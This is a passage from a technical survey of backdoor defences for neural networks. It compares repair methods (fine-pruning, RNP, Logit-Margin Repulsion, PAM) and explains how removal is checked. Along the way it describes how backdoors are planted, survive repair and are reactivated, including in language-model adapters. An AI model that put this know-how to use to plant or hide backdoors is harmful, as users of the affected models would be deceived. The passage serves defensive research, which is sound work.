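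Target identification also depends on a strong attack. In the main tests, which used a poisoning rate of 20%, the list of suspects contained the true target for 96% of the CIFAR-10 models. At 1%, the rate in the running example, it did so for only 42%. When the two searches agreed on a class, that class was correct 97% of the time at the 20% rate but only 45% of the time at 1%. The method therefore committed to a wrong class in more than half of these cases at the 1% rate, although Arazzi and Nocera say that it widens its list instead.

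### Narcissus and other triggers that resist removal

In the usual attacks, the trigger is an arbitrary pattern that has nothing to do with the target class. Narcissus, the clean-label attack of Zeng and colleagues, uses a trigger that resembles the target class from the network's point of view. The attacker needs examples of that class and some related public images, but nothing from the other classes in the training set. They first train a stand-in network on the public images and fine-tune it on the target class. They then compute a faint pattern that makes this network as confident as possible in the target:

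$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{x \in \text{target class}} L\big(f_{\text{stand-in}}(x + \delta),\, t\big)$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ is 16/255, about 6% of the range of pixel values. The attacker adds the pattern to a few target-class images, then uses a version three times as strong once the victim's network is deployed.

On CIFAR-10, an attack with 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the training set, had a success rate of 97.4%. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack reached only 3.2% with the same number of images. On a set of celebrity faces, three poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 99.9%.

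Fine-pruning barely affected a Narcissus backdoor that had a success rate of 97.1% before the repair. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 clean images and tried several learning rates. At 0.001, the success rate after the repair was between 94.5% and 96.5%, and at 0.01 it was about 91%. Any rate above 0.01 left the network no better than random guessing, so no setting removed the backdoor and left the network usable. They suggest that the trigger activates many of the same units as real members of the target class, which would leave few dormant units to prune.

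I-BAU worked better, but its results were erratic, and the attack still had some effect after 100 rounds. The recognisable objects mentioned above appeared in this test before the trigger was fully gone. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the trigger is as persistent as the real features of the class, and that removing it must therefore reduce accuracy.

Later results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for a defender who knows the target class. Arazzi and Nocera repaired four CIFAR-10 networks with Narcissus backdoors, whose attack success rates were all near 100% before repair. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in per cent. The third column shows results when they gave the method the true target class, and the last shows results when the method had to find it.

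| Network | Clean accuracy before | Target known | Target not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.3 | 72.3 / 0.5 | 71.9 / 1.6 |
| VGG-19 | 87.4 | 82.5 / 0.2 | 84.3 / 76.2 |
| DenseNet | 89.6 | 87.7 / 8.7 | 87.1 / 0.1 |
| Vision transformer | 52.0 | 38.0 / 0.0 | 38.0 / 0.0 |

The results in the last column are optimistic. None of the detectors tested could reliably identify the target class, so the method repaired each suspected class in turn and kept the repair that made the attack fail. On the ResNet-18, repairing the true target cut the attack's success rate by 54 points, while repairing any of the three other suspected classes had no effect. This test is convincing in research, but it requires the trigger. For the VGG-19, the true target was not among the suspected classes. Repairing every class at once did not solve the problem, since it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 22 points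 and left the attack's success rate on the VGG-19 at 100%. The ResNet-18 and the transformer were also weak classifiers before the repair, so it is unclear how well these results carry over to better ones.

Other attacks make removal harder by adding a training penalty that keeps the network's internal features for triggered images close to those for clean ones. The attacker must be able to influence training, as a dishonest contractor can. An early, related attack, which Liu and colleagues designed to withstand pruning, makes clean and triggered inputs use the same units.

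Arazzi and Nocera tested an attack aimed at their own method. The attacker knew how the detector worked, but not how the repair did, and trained the network to make its last hidden layer look clean. They could not produce a backdoor that both evaded the detector and was impossible to remove. The trigger had to spread over the image to escape reconstruction, and brief fine-tuning on clean data could then usually erase the backdoor.

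The exception was a full-image trigger with this extra training. During the repair, its success rate swung between 0% and 100% from one pass through the data to the next without settling. Arazzi and Nocera report that there was always a pass with a low rate, and that they could keep the network from that pass. A defender without the trigger would not know which pass to choose, and could stop at one where the backdoor works every time.

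## Removing a backdoor with only a few clean samples

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far with 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, equal to 5% of the training set. Many defenders have far fewer, because a downloaded model usually comes without its training data. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) notes that privacy concerns often prevent access to that data. An attacker may not need any data, since *DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in a released vision transformer by editing its weights directly.

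ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, so a 1% clean set would contain 12,000. Checking them by hand at ten seconds each would take 33 hours. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, argue that even 1% may be unrealistic for a large dataset and that percentages make results hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, 1% means 50 images per class, but on Tiny-ImageNet it means five. They therefore count images per class.

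### What goes wrong with very few images

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and can easily memorise ten images. Dunnett and colleagues used two images per class to fine-tune a network with a BadNets backdoor, and repeated the test with five different draws of images. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to an average of 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The attack success rate averaged 22.9%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. With this much variation, a defender who has only one draw could get a result far from these averages.

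Methods that search for suspicious neurons, such as ANP, also become unreliable with few clean samples. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that when ANP perturbs the weights using plenty of clean images, the network's predictions favour the target class. With only ten images, the predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes, so ANP could no longer identify the neurons involved in the backdoor.

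A small clean sample may contain no examples of some classes. If a defender draws ten CIFAR-10 images at random, about 3.5 of the ten classes will be missing on average, and the chance of getting every class is about 1 in 2,800. Fine-tuning on these images could reduce accuracy on the missing classes without the defender noticing. Choosing one image per class avoids this, but ten images are still too few to show when to stop pruning.

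### Repairs that need one image per class or none

Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, needs no images. A small trigger has to change the network's output a great deal, so the channels that carry it should amplify their input unusually strongly. CLP estimates this amplification from the weights. For channel $k$ of a convolutional layer, it computes

$$\sigma_k = \left|\frac{\gamma_k}{s_k}\right| \, \|W_k\|_2$$

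where $W_k$ is the channel's weights arranged as a matrix and $\|W_k\|_2$ is its largest singular value. The factors $\gamma_k$ and $s_k$ come from batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel with statistics recorded during training. The defender prunes every channel that lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the layer's mean. If the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation 0.2 and the chosen number 3, the cut-off is 1.6.

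CLP takes little compute but often fails to remove the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues ran it with default settings on a PreActResNet-18. CLP lowered the success rate of the BPP attack, whose trigger reduces the number of colours in the image, from 99.9% to 5.5%. But BadNets still succeeded 95.2% of the time, Blended 91.1%, and an attack with a low-frequency trigger 98.5%.

Adversarial weight masking (AWM), the method of Chai and Chen, is meant to work with one image per class. Since disturbing the weights reveals little with ten images, AWM searches for a universal perturbation $\Delta$ of the images, as I-BAU does. It then learns a mask $m$ that makes the network resist it:

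$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^d} \; \alpha L\big(f_{m \odot \theta}(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\Delta\|_1 \le \tau} L\big(f_{m \odot \theta}(x + \Delta), y\big) + \gamma \|m\|_1$$

The bound $\tau$ limits the total size of the pattern, and the last term encourages small mask values. The defender sets all $d$ masks to 1, searches for a pattern, adjusts the masks against it, and starts again with a new pattern. I-BAU lets training change the weights freely, whereas AWM can only shrink them, which leaves less room for overfitting. AWM also has a separate mask for each weight, while ANP removes whole channels, which can destroy useful features in a small network.

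Chai and Chen report that AWM removes backdoors with one image per class, where ANP and I-BAU fail, but their standard for success is lenient. They count a removal as successful if the attack success rate falls below 15%. That rate includes images of the target class, which add about 10 points on CIFAR-10. If the network classifies nearly all target-class images correctly, a rate of 15% means the trigger still works on about 5.6% of the other images.

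Guan and colleagues' Shapley pruning also works with ten CIFAR-10 images. It first reconstructs a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, and then estimates how much each neuron contributes to that trigger's success. Measuring this by removing one neuron at a time can be misleading. If either of two neurons is enough to make the trigger work every time, removing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless.

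The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, solves this by averaging over every order $O$ in which the defender could remove all $n$ neurons. If $A(S)$ is the trigger's success rate when only the neurons in $S$ remain, and $S_O^i$ is the set left after the removal of neuron $i$, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \Big[ A\big(S_O^i \cup \{i\}\big) - A\big(S_O^i\big) \Big]$$

In the example, removing the first neuron makes no difference, and removing the second lowers the attack's success rate by 100 points. Each neuron is second in one of the two orders, so each has a value of 50. A real network has too many orders to try them all, so Guan and colleagues sample some at random. They stop removing neurons in a given order once the attack's success rate falls below a threshold such as 20%, and they test the most suspicious neurons more often. The defender then prunes the neurons with the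 highest values and fine-tunes the network briefly.

The method needed to prune only about 1% of neurons, compared with about 70% for fine-pruning. On German traffic signs, the attack success rate fell to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. But if trigger inversion finds the wrong pattern, the Shapley values will identify the wrong neurons.

### Pruning with gradients from triggered images

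Dunnett and colleagues also start from triggered images, but they use gradients to find the filters to prune. They label each triggered image correctly and compute the network's loss. A large gradient at a filter suggests that the filter does much to keep the trigger working. The defender then repeats the following steps:

1. Average the absolute gradient over the weights of each filter.
2. Set the filter with the highest average to zero.
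3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit, or when the loss on triggered images has stopped improving.

The defender then fine-tunes the network on the clean images and on the triggered images with their correct labels. The table compares this repair with others, using a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both as percentages averaged over five runs.

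| Repair | BadNets, 2 images per class | BadNets, 100 per class | Blended, 2 per class | Blended, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 / 94.8 | 91.8 / 94.8 | 93.6 / 99.7 | 93.6 / 99.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.5 / 22.9 | 89.6 / 1.8 | 90.1 / 99.8 | 92.9 / 96.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 79.4 / 0.4 | 91.5 / 0.9 | 83.4 / 13.3 | 92.2 / 14.2 |
| NAD | 32.7 / 10.8 | 88.2 / 1.8 | 74.1 / 83.6 | 92.3 / 88.7 |
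| FT-SAM | 39.4 / 6.9 | 90.3 / 1.2 | 40.0 / 3.3 | 91.8 / 12.8 |
| ANP | 84.4 / 2.4 | 85.0 / 0.0 | 86.8 / 47.1 | 86.6 / 3.6 |
| Gradient pruning | 88.8 / 13.2 | 90.9 / 7.3 | 85.6 / 31.5 | 88.9 / 3.3 |

With two images per class, FT-SAM mostly stops the attacks by ruining the network's accuracy. Gradient pruning preserves much more accuracy but removes less of the backdoor. ANP did well against BadNets here with only one image per class for training and one for validation, so the failure that Chai and Chen observed does not always occur.

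The comparison gives gradient pruning an advantage, because Dunnett and colleagues assume that the defender can add the attacker's trigger to a copy of each clean image. They acknowledge that this limits the method to cases where the defender can reconstruct the trigger faithfully. Even with this advantage and 100 images per class, the BPP attack succeeded 43.6% of the time on average.

### Exposing the backdoor by unlearning everything else

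*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, RNP, that needs more images, typically 500 on CIFAR-10, but no trigger. RNP first trains the network to raise its loss on the clean images until accuracy drops to about 10%. This mainly damages the neurons that respond to clean images. The backdoor largely survives, and the damaged network tends to assign every image to the attacker's target class.

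The defender then freezes the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and tries to restore accuracy on the same images by adjusting a single mask value for each filter:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \; L\big(f_{m \odot \hat\theta}(x), y\big)$$

If the damaged network classifies everything as "bird", training can make it classify trucks correctly again by turning down the filters that favour "bird". Filters whose masks end up close to zero are therefore suspicious, and the defender prunes them from the original, undamaged network. The masks must be coarser than the weights, because when Li and colleagues let individual neurons recover instead, training reversed the damage without exposing the backdoor.

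Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP lowered the average attack success rate from 96.3% to 5.0% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. With ANP, the success rate fell to 14.2% and clean accuracy to 90.6%. RNP also worked against a version of BadNets that gives every class its own target, cutting the success rate from 92.2% to 1.2%. Li and colleagues designed two attacks against RNP, their own method, and these still succeeded 13.2% and 18.1% of the time after the repair.

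The pruning threshold can determine whether the repair works. In one BadNets test, removing 23 neurons left the attack success rate at 81%, with a clean accuracy of 92.8%. Removing 41 reduced the success rate to 0.2%, with a clean accuracy of 92.2%. A defender without the trigger couldn't measure the attack success rate and would see only the 0.6-point difference in accuracy.

More clean data can make RNP worse. For the clean-label and input-aware attacks, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the clean set grew to 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that unlearning with more images makes it easier to prune useful neurons by mistake. RNP also works less well when little of the training data is poisoned. At the running example's poisoning rate of 1%, it reduced BadNets' success rate to 5.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 84.8%. With 250 poisoned images, clean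 accuracy dropped to 56.3%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 77.3%.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion step by step

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) borrows the idea of unlearning to find the target class. Its method, LMR, then pushes the network away from that class. It works with logits, the scores a network gives the classes before turning them into probabilities. A trigger succeeds when it raises the target's logit above all the others, so LMR is designed to leave a gap that the trigger can't close.

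**Find the class.** The defender raises the loss on a small batch of clean images, as in RNP. With the resulting weights $\theta'$, they compute a score for each class $k$ over the $m$ images in the batch:

$$s(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_{\theta'}(k \mid x_i)$$

The class with the highest score becomes the suspected target $c$. For example, if the damaged network gives "bird" a probability of 0.8 on one image and 0.5 on another, the score of "bird" is −0.46. A class with a probability of 0.1 on both images has a score of −2.30.

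**Widen the margin.** The defender trains the network with a loss that has three parts. The first is ordinary cross-entropy, but only for images whose label is not $c$, so that training does not reinforce the suspected class. The second penalises a high logit $z_c$ on those same images:

$$L_{\text{DSC}} = \max\Big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j + m_1\Big)$$

Suppose a clean image of a truck has a logit of 1 for "bird" and its highest other logit is 3. With a margin $m_1$ of 3, the penalty is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. Training can remove this penalty by, for instance, lowering the "bird" logit to 0. If the square adds 2.5 to the "bird" logit and changes nothing else, it would have raised that logit to 3.5 before the repair, enough to beat 3. After the repair it raises the logit only to 2.5 and the attack fails, although a trigger that adds 3.5 would still succeed.

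This penalty only compares "bird" with the best of the other classes, which need not be the right one. The third part therefore asks the true class $y$ to lead every other class by a smaller margin $m_2$:

$$L_{\text{CM}} = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y + m_2\Big)$$

If the truck image has a logit of 3.0 for "truck" and 2.8 for "ship", a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.3. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus $\alpha L_{\text{DSC}} + \beta L_{\text{CM}}$. Yang and colleagues set $m_1 = 3$, $m_2 = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Training stops after a fixed number of passes, or once the network does no better than chance on real birds.

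**Prune.** The final layer has one weight for each pair of class and feature. For each feature $j$, the defender measures how much its weight for the suspected class changed during the previous step:

$$s_j = \big| W^{\text{after}}_{c,j} - W^{\text{before}}_{c,j} \big|$$

A weight that fell from 0.80 to 0.10 scores 0.70, while one that moved from 0.30 to 0.25 scores 0.05. The defender permanently disconnects the highest-scoring features from every class.

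The network can no longer recognise birds reliably, so in the last step, **recovery**, the defender fine-tunes it on all the clean images, now including the birds. The pruning is meant to stop this fine-tuning from rebuilding the backdoor.

### What LMR achieved

The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for their defence and seven others, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. The second column averages nine ordinary attacks. The third averages three conditional backdoors, two activated by quantisation and one by pruning. For these, Yang and colleagues repaired the uncompressed model and then measured the compressed one. MNP, a 2024 method, prunes neurons according to the size of their weights. EFRAP and LACPDA are specific to quantisation.

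| Repair | Nine ordinary attacks | Three conditional backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55 / 96.80 | 89.03 / 99.77 |
| Fine-pruning | 89.26 / 24.64 | 88.96 / 58.51 |
| NAD | 89.77 / 23.15 | 87.28 / 16.05 |
| I-BAU | 90.16 / 15.94 | 88.88 / 32.25 |
| RNP | 93.00 / 13.56 | 87.50 / 29.53 |
| MNP | 93.21 / 3.42 | 85.06 / 2.14 |
| EFRAP | 95.51 / 89.41 | 91.80 / 33.53 |
| LACPDA | 95.14 / 81.42 | 91.79 / 34.08 |
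| LMR | 95.03 / 0.53 | 89.03 / 0.72 |

LMR has by far the best balance in the first column. Most of its lead over RNP comes from one attack, DFST, which still succeeded 99.9% of the time after RNP was applied. The other eight attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average after RNP. Li and colleagues had earlier measured a 4.6% success rate for DFST after RNP. According to the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), the paper's version of DFST plants the backdoor deep in the network's features, which makes RNP much less effective.

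Yang and colleagues tested LMR against BadNets and LIRA, whose trigger is invisible. With only ten clean images, LMR reduced attack success to about 0.5%. A larger clean set mainly improved accuracy on clean inputs. With 500 images, the method took only 22 seconds on a single graphics card.

Robust accuracy did not always recover fully. On Tiny-ImageNet with 100 classes, LMR cut the Blended attack's success rate to 0.1%, but the network classified only 55.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 73.6% of clean ones.

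### Why the margin may not be the whole explanation

The mathematical argument for LMR concerns the final layer. Let $g(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} z_j(x)$, which is negative when the network does not choose the suspected class. Let $v(x)$ be the change that the trigger causes in the features entering the final layer, and $b$ the strongest other class before the trigger appears. Since the logits are a linear function of these features,

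$$g(T(x)) \;\le\; g(x) + \|w_c - w_b\| \cdot \|v(x)\|$$

where $w_c$ and $w_b$ are the final-layer weights of the two classes. If $g(x)$ is at most $-m_1$ and the last term never exceeds $m_1$, the trigger cannot succeed. But the defender cannot compute $v(x)$ without the trigger, so they cannot check the second condition. Yang and colleagues chose a margin of 3 because it worked in their experiments.

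The size of a margin also means little on its own. Doubling all the weights and biases in the final layer turns a gap of 1.5 into a gap of 3, but it also doubles the trigger's effect on the logits. LMR therefore has to weaken that effect as well as widen the margin. It did so, as plots in the supplement show the feature change $v(x)$ shrinking during training.

The same plots make the role of the penalty less clear. In the original backdoored network, the highest non-target logit on a clean image was typically already 6 to 8 above the target logit, so a margin of 3 would produce no penalty for such an image. Yang and colleagues used margins of up to 10 in their ablation, which switched parts of the loss on and off. They also chose a low learning rate so that ordinary training alone would not remove the backdoor. The table gives the BadNets attack success rates in per cent.

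| Loss used for the repair | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Selective cross-entropy and suppression, $m_1 = 1$ | 69.6 | 83.8 |
| The same with $m_1 = 2$ | 42.8 | 21.4 |
| The same with $m_1 = 5$ | 36.0 | 2.9 |
| The same with $m_1 = 10$ | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Selective cross-entropy and $L_{\text{CM}}$, no suppression | 9.8 | 64.9 |
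| All three parts, $m_1 = 10$ | 0.7 | 0.9 |

On the ResNet-18, the suppression loss became very effective only at a margin of 10, which exceeds the gap clean images already had. At a margin of 5, it had less effect than $L_{\text{CM}}$, which was meant only to provide stability. The main experiments still reached 0.5% with a margin of 3, so the higher learning rate or the pruning step may explain much of this result. The ablation does not test LMR without pruning.

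### Checking the claims

All these figures come from the inventors of LMR, and no one appears to have replicated them independently yet, although the code is public. The size of the clean set is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender has about 1% of the training set, which is 500 CIFAR-10 images, but say elsewhere that they drew 1% of the test set, which is 100 images. In their experiment on the size of the clean set, the percentages refer to the training set, so 0.02% means ten images.

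If the clean images came from the test set, some of them were probably also used to measure the result, because one of the plots counts errors over all 10,000 test images. Testing on these images is poor practice but can barely have affected the averages. At an accuracy of 95%, the network would already have classified about 95 of the 100 images correctly, so memorising all of them would have raised its measured accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points.

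The result for the conditional backdoor that pruning activates needs a larger correction. The main table lists it under 1% clean data, with a clean accuracy of 84.08% and an attack success rate of 1.54%. The supplement reports the same numbers for an experiment that used about 1,000 training images, plus another 10% of the data to guide the pruning. The result is therefore not evidence that LMR can remove this kind of backdoor with a small clean set.

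The repair also lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy before pruning, from 90.9% to 84.7%. On a VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from 87.7% to 80.3%, and the attack still succeeded 12.9% of the time at a pruning rate of 60%. The results were better for quantisation, where LMR reduced attack success to below 0.6% on three network types and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* reports identical results for the Blended attack on a VGG-16 and a MobileNet-V2. All six measurements match to two decimal places, so one set looks like a copying error.

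LMR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class. In the supplement's tests, which covered eleven single-target attacks on five combinations of network and dataset, the search found the right class every time. If each class has its own target, suppressing one logit doesn't suppress the others. The search always returns some class, even for a clean model, so the defender can't use it to determine whether a backdoor exists.

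The default poisoning rate in these tests was 10%. At 1%, Arazzi and Nocera's search for the target class became much less reliable, and RNP, which also relies on unlearning, lost accuracy. LMR may have the same problem.

Yang and colleagues did not test an attack designed against LMR. An adaptive attacker who controls training could try to hide the target class from the unlearning step or make the trigger's effect on the logits much larger than the margin. It would be simpler to use several target classes.

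### When the clean set is not really clean

A defender can get clean images by taking new photographs, using a public test set, sifting them from suspect training data with a method such as Meta-Sift, or reconstructing them from the model. Images from the model's supplier are a poor choice, since a dishonest supplier could poison them too. Most repair methods designed for very few images assume that those images are clean, so how they behave with a poisoned set is an open question.

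The steps of LMR suggest that it could fail if one of the defender's samples is poisoned. Suppose the defender has one image per class, and the only "bird" is really a truck with the square on it. The cross-entropy and suppression terms exclude images labelled "bird", so the mistake has little effect while the margin widens. But the recovery step then trains the network to recognise birds from this one image, and the easiest feature to learn is again the square. Pruning may block some of the old connections, but training can build new ones from the features that remain. The defender can prevent this case by looking at the ten images, though that may not catch clean-label poison.

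Images from another source have trustworthy labels but may differ from the training data in lighting, background or resolution. Chai and Chen assume the clean images come from the training set or the same distribution, and Li and colleagues use a subset of the training data. LMR enforces its margin only on the images it is given. If a defender repairs a traffic-sign network with daytime photographs, the margin may not hold for images taken at night.

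The closest evidence comes from a version of Shapley pruning that uses no real images. Guan and colleagues adjust artificial images until their statistics match those stored in the network's batch-normalisation layers. Pruning with these images reduced accuracy more than pruning with real ones. To limit the loss, they calculate a second Shapley value for each neuron's contribution to clean accuracy and prune only neurons that matter to the backdoor but contribute little to ordinary classification.

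## Checking that the backdoor is gone and what removal cost

A repaired model is acceptable if its clean accuracy has hardly changed, the trigger no longer works, and later compression or fine-tuning does not make it work again. Clean images are enough to check accuracy, but the other two checks require the trigger.

According to Reese and colleagues, in the repair rounds of the TrojAI programme NIST kept clean and triggered test images for each model and gave competitors the model and sometimes a few examples. After the repair, NIST ran the model on both sets of images. A real defender has no triggered images and needs a substitute for them.

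### Substitutes for the missing trigger

The closest substitute for the attacker's trigger is one that the defender reconstructs by inversion. The defender stamps it on clean images from classes other than the suspected target and counts how many the repaired model still assigns to that target. If the repair used the same reconstruction, passing this test shows little more than that the retraining worked, so the defender should run a new search, preferably with a different method. The test also needs enough images. If the trigger fails on all 10 images tested, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With 300 images, the limit falls to 1%.

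Reconstructed triggers are also imperfect. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared repairs that used the real trigger with repairs that used a reconstructed one. Both lowered the attack success rate, but only the repairs that used the real trigger withstood the relearning test described below.

A defender can also plant a test backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, apply the same repair, and measure the result exactly. The repair is too weak if the test backdoor survives, but the original may remain even if the test backdoor disappears. In one experiment, *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) planted a second backdoor in a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search agent, and then trained the retriever to unlearn it. On 512 training pairs, the planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and then fell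 to 0%, while the original backdoor persisted.

The test backdoor should be difficult to remove. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD brought the success rate of BadNets to 5% or less in every run. Against four other attacks, including Blended, these defenses reached that level in only 1 of 69 runs.

A higher poisoning rate in the test backdoor does not always make removal harder. Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply. In one clean-label test, the backdoored network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning had more errors to correct at the higher rate and changed the network more, which may explain the drop. A defender who plants test backdoors should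 therefore try several poisoning rates.

Another check is to scan the repaired model again. If the repair worked, the pattern Neural Cleanse finds for the suspected class should have grown to about the size of those for the other classes. But the scan's verdict is unreliable on its own, and a flag after the repair may be a false alarm. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of 50 models that had no working backdoor and at most ten poisoned images in their training data.

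Finally, the defender should test the model in the form in which it will run, because conditional backdoors activate only after compression or adaptation, and backdoors can also survive distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an old one. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that still succeeded more than 96% of the time after distillation on clean data. Many researchers expect such distillation to remove a backdoor because the trigger never appears in clean data, but this backdoor is built around patterns that many ordinary images already contain. The attacker changes only the labels of such images during training.

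### When a low attack success rate misleads

Even a test with the real trigger can be misleading, because a repair can stop the trigger from working without removing what the network learned about it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much remains. They select the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger and compare their activations on triggered images across models. Let $S_R^l$ be the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network in layer $l$, and $S_C^l$ the similarity between a clean network and the backdoored one. Averaged over $N$ layers, the backdoor existence coefficient is

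$$\mathrm{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_R^l - S_C^l}{1 - S_C^l}$$

If the similarities in a layer are 0.85 and 0.40, that layer contributes 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. A coefficient of 0 means the repaired network is no more similar to the backdoored one than a clean network is, and 1 means these activations have not changed. The coefficient often stayed high after repairs that brought attack success close to zero. It was highest for FST, which reinitialises the final layer before fine-tuning, and lower for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU.

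Zhu and colleagues then looked for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent for seven attacks on a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the third column the attacker can read the repaired network's weights, and in the last column they can only query it.

| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
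|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| NAD | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 |
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |

Neural Cleanse starts from a high rate because it left the success rates of four of the seven attacks unchanged. This is presumably because its detector did not flag those models.

These rates overstate how much of the backdoor survived, because small changes to an image can also fool a network that never had one. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is the difference in success rates between clean and repaired networks, which was small on CIFAR-10. When Zhu and colleagues attacked both in the same way with access to the weights, they succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean networks and 93.9% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 57.0% and 59.9%. The difference was much larger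 on Tiny-ImageNet, where attacks with access to the weights succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean networks and 71.0% on repaired ones.

Adding random noise to every query offered little protection. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell to 70% or less, and the altered trigger still worked more than half the time.

Min and colleagues used a relearning test, which gives clearer evidence. They fine-tuned each repaired network for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. If the backdoor were gone, the network should have learned it no faster than a clean one. The attack success rate returned to about 82% on average after ANP and 85% after FST. It stayed low in clean networks and in networks they had repaired with the real trigger and correct labels, so the fine-tuning was too short to create a backdoor from nothing.

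Min and colleagues also found changes to triggered inputs that had an effect similar to this retraining. These changes raised the attack success rate on repaired networks by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean networks. However, the researchers used a retrained copy of the repaired network to design them. Changes designed for one repair method had an average success rate of 32.1% on networks repaired by other methods.

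Relearning is a practical danger when an operator keeps training a model on data from users or the web, because an attacker could slip a few triggered examples into that data. Later work found the same weakness in other kinds of models. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate after fine-pruning or CLP. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), the attack success rate of a repaired language-model adapter rose from 0% to 100% after one pass through five poisoned examples. The same training left the base model at 0%.

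### Repairs that resist relearning

To find out why the repair with the real trigger lasted, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

The mixture is the repaired network at $t = 1$ and the backdoored one at $t = 0$. With ordinary repairs, it regained more than 20% attack success once the backdoored network made up more than half of it. After a repair with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored network's share exceeded about 80%. Ordinary repairs seem to leave the weights too close to the original ones, so a little training can undo them.

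Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the weights further away. The defender trains on clean images and on images with reconstructed triggers, all with correct labels. At each step they move a distance $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored ones, and compute the gradient there:

$$\tilde{W} = W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde{W})$$

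Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at perturbed weights, but PAM perturbs them in the direction in which the backdoor is likely to reappear. The loss is higher at those weights, so the correction is larger.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, PAM lowered the average attack success rate to 2.2%, and relearning raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, PAM lowered clean accuracy from 73.1% to 68.2%, and the attack success rate after relearning was 7.5%. Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.9 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and to 0.5 for the other two, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack. They report that values above 0.3 all give similar results, and suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set limit.

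*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that PAM resisted re-activation after BadNets, WaNet and input-aware attacks, but not after Refool, SIG or Narcissus. With the paper's own method, BI-BAU, the average attack success rate after re-activation was 12.5%, and no other method came close to a repair that used the real trigger.

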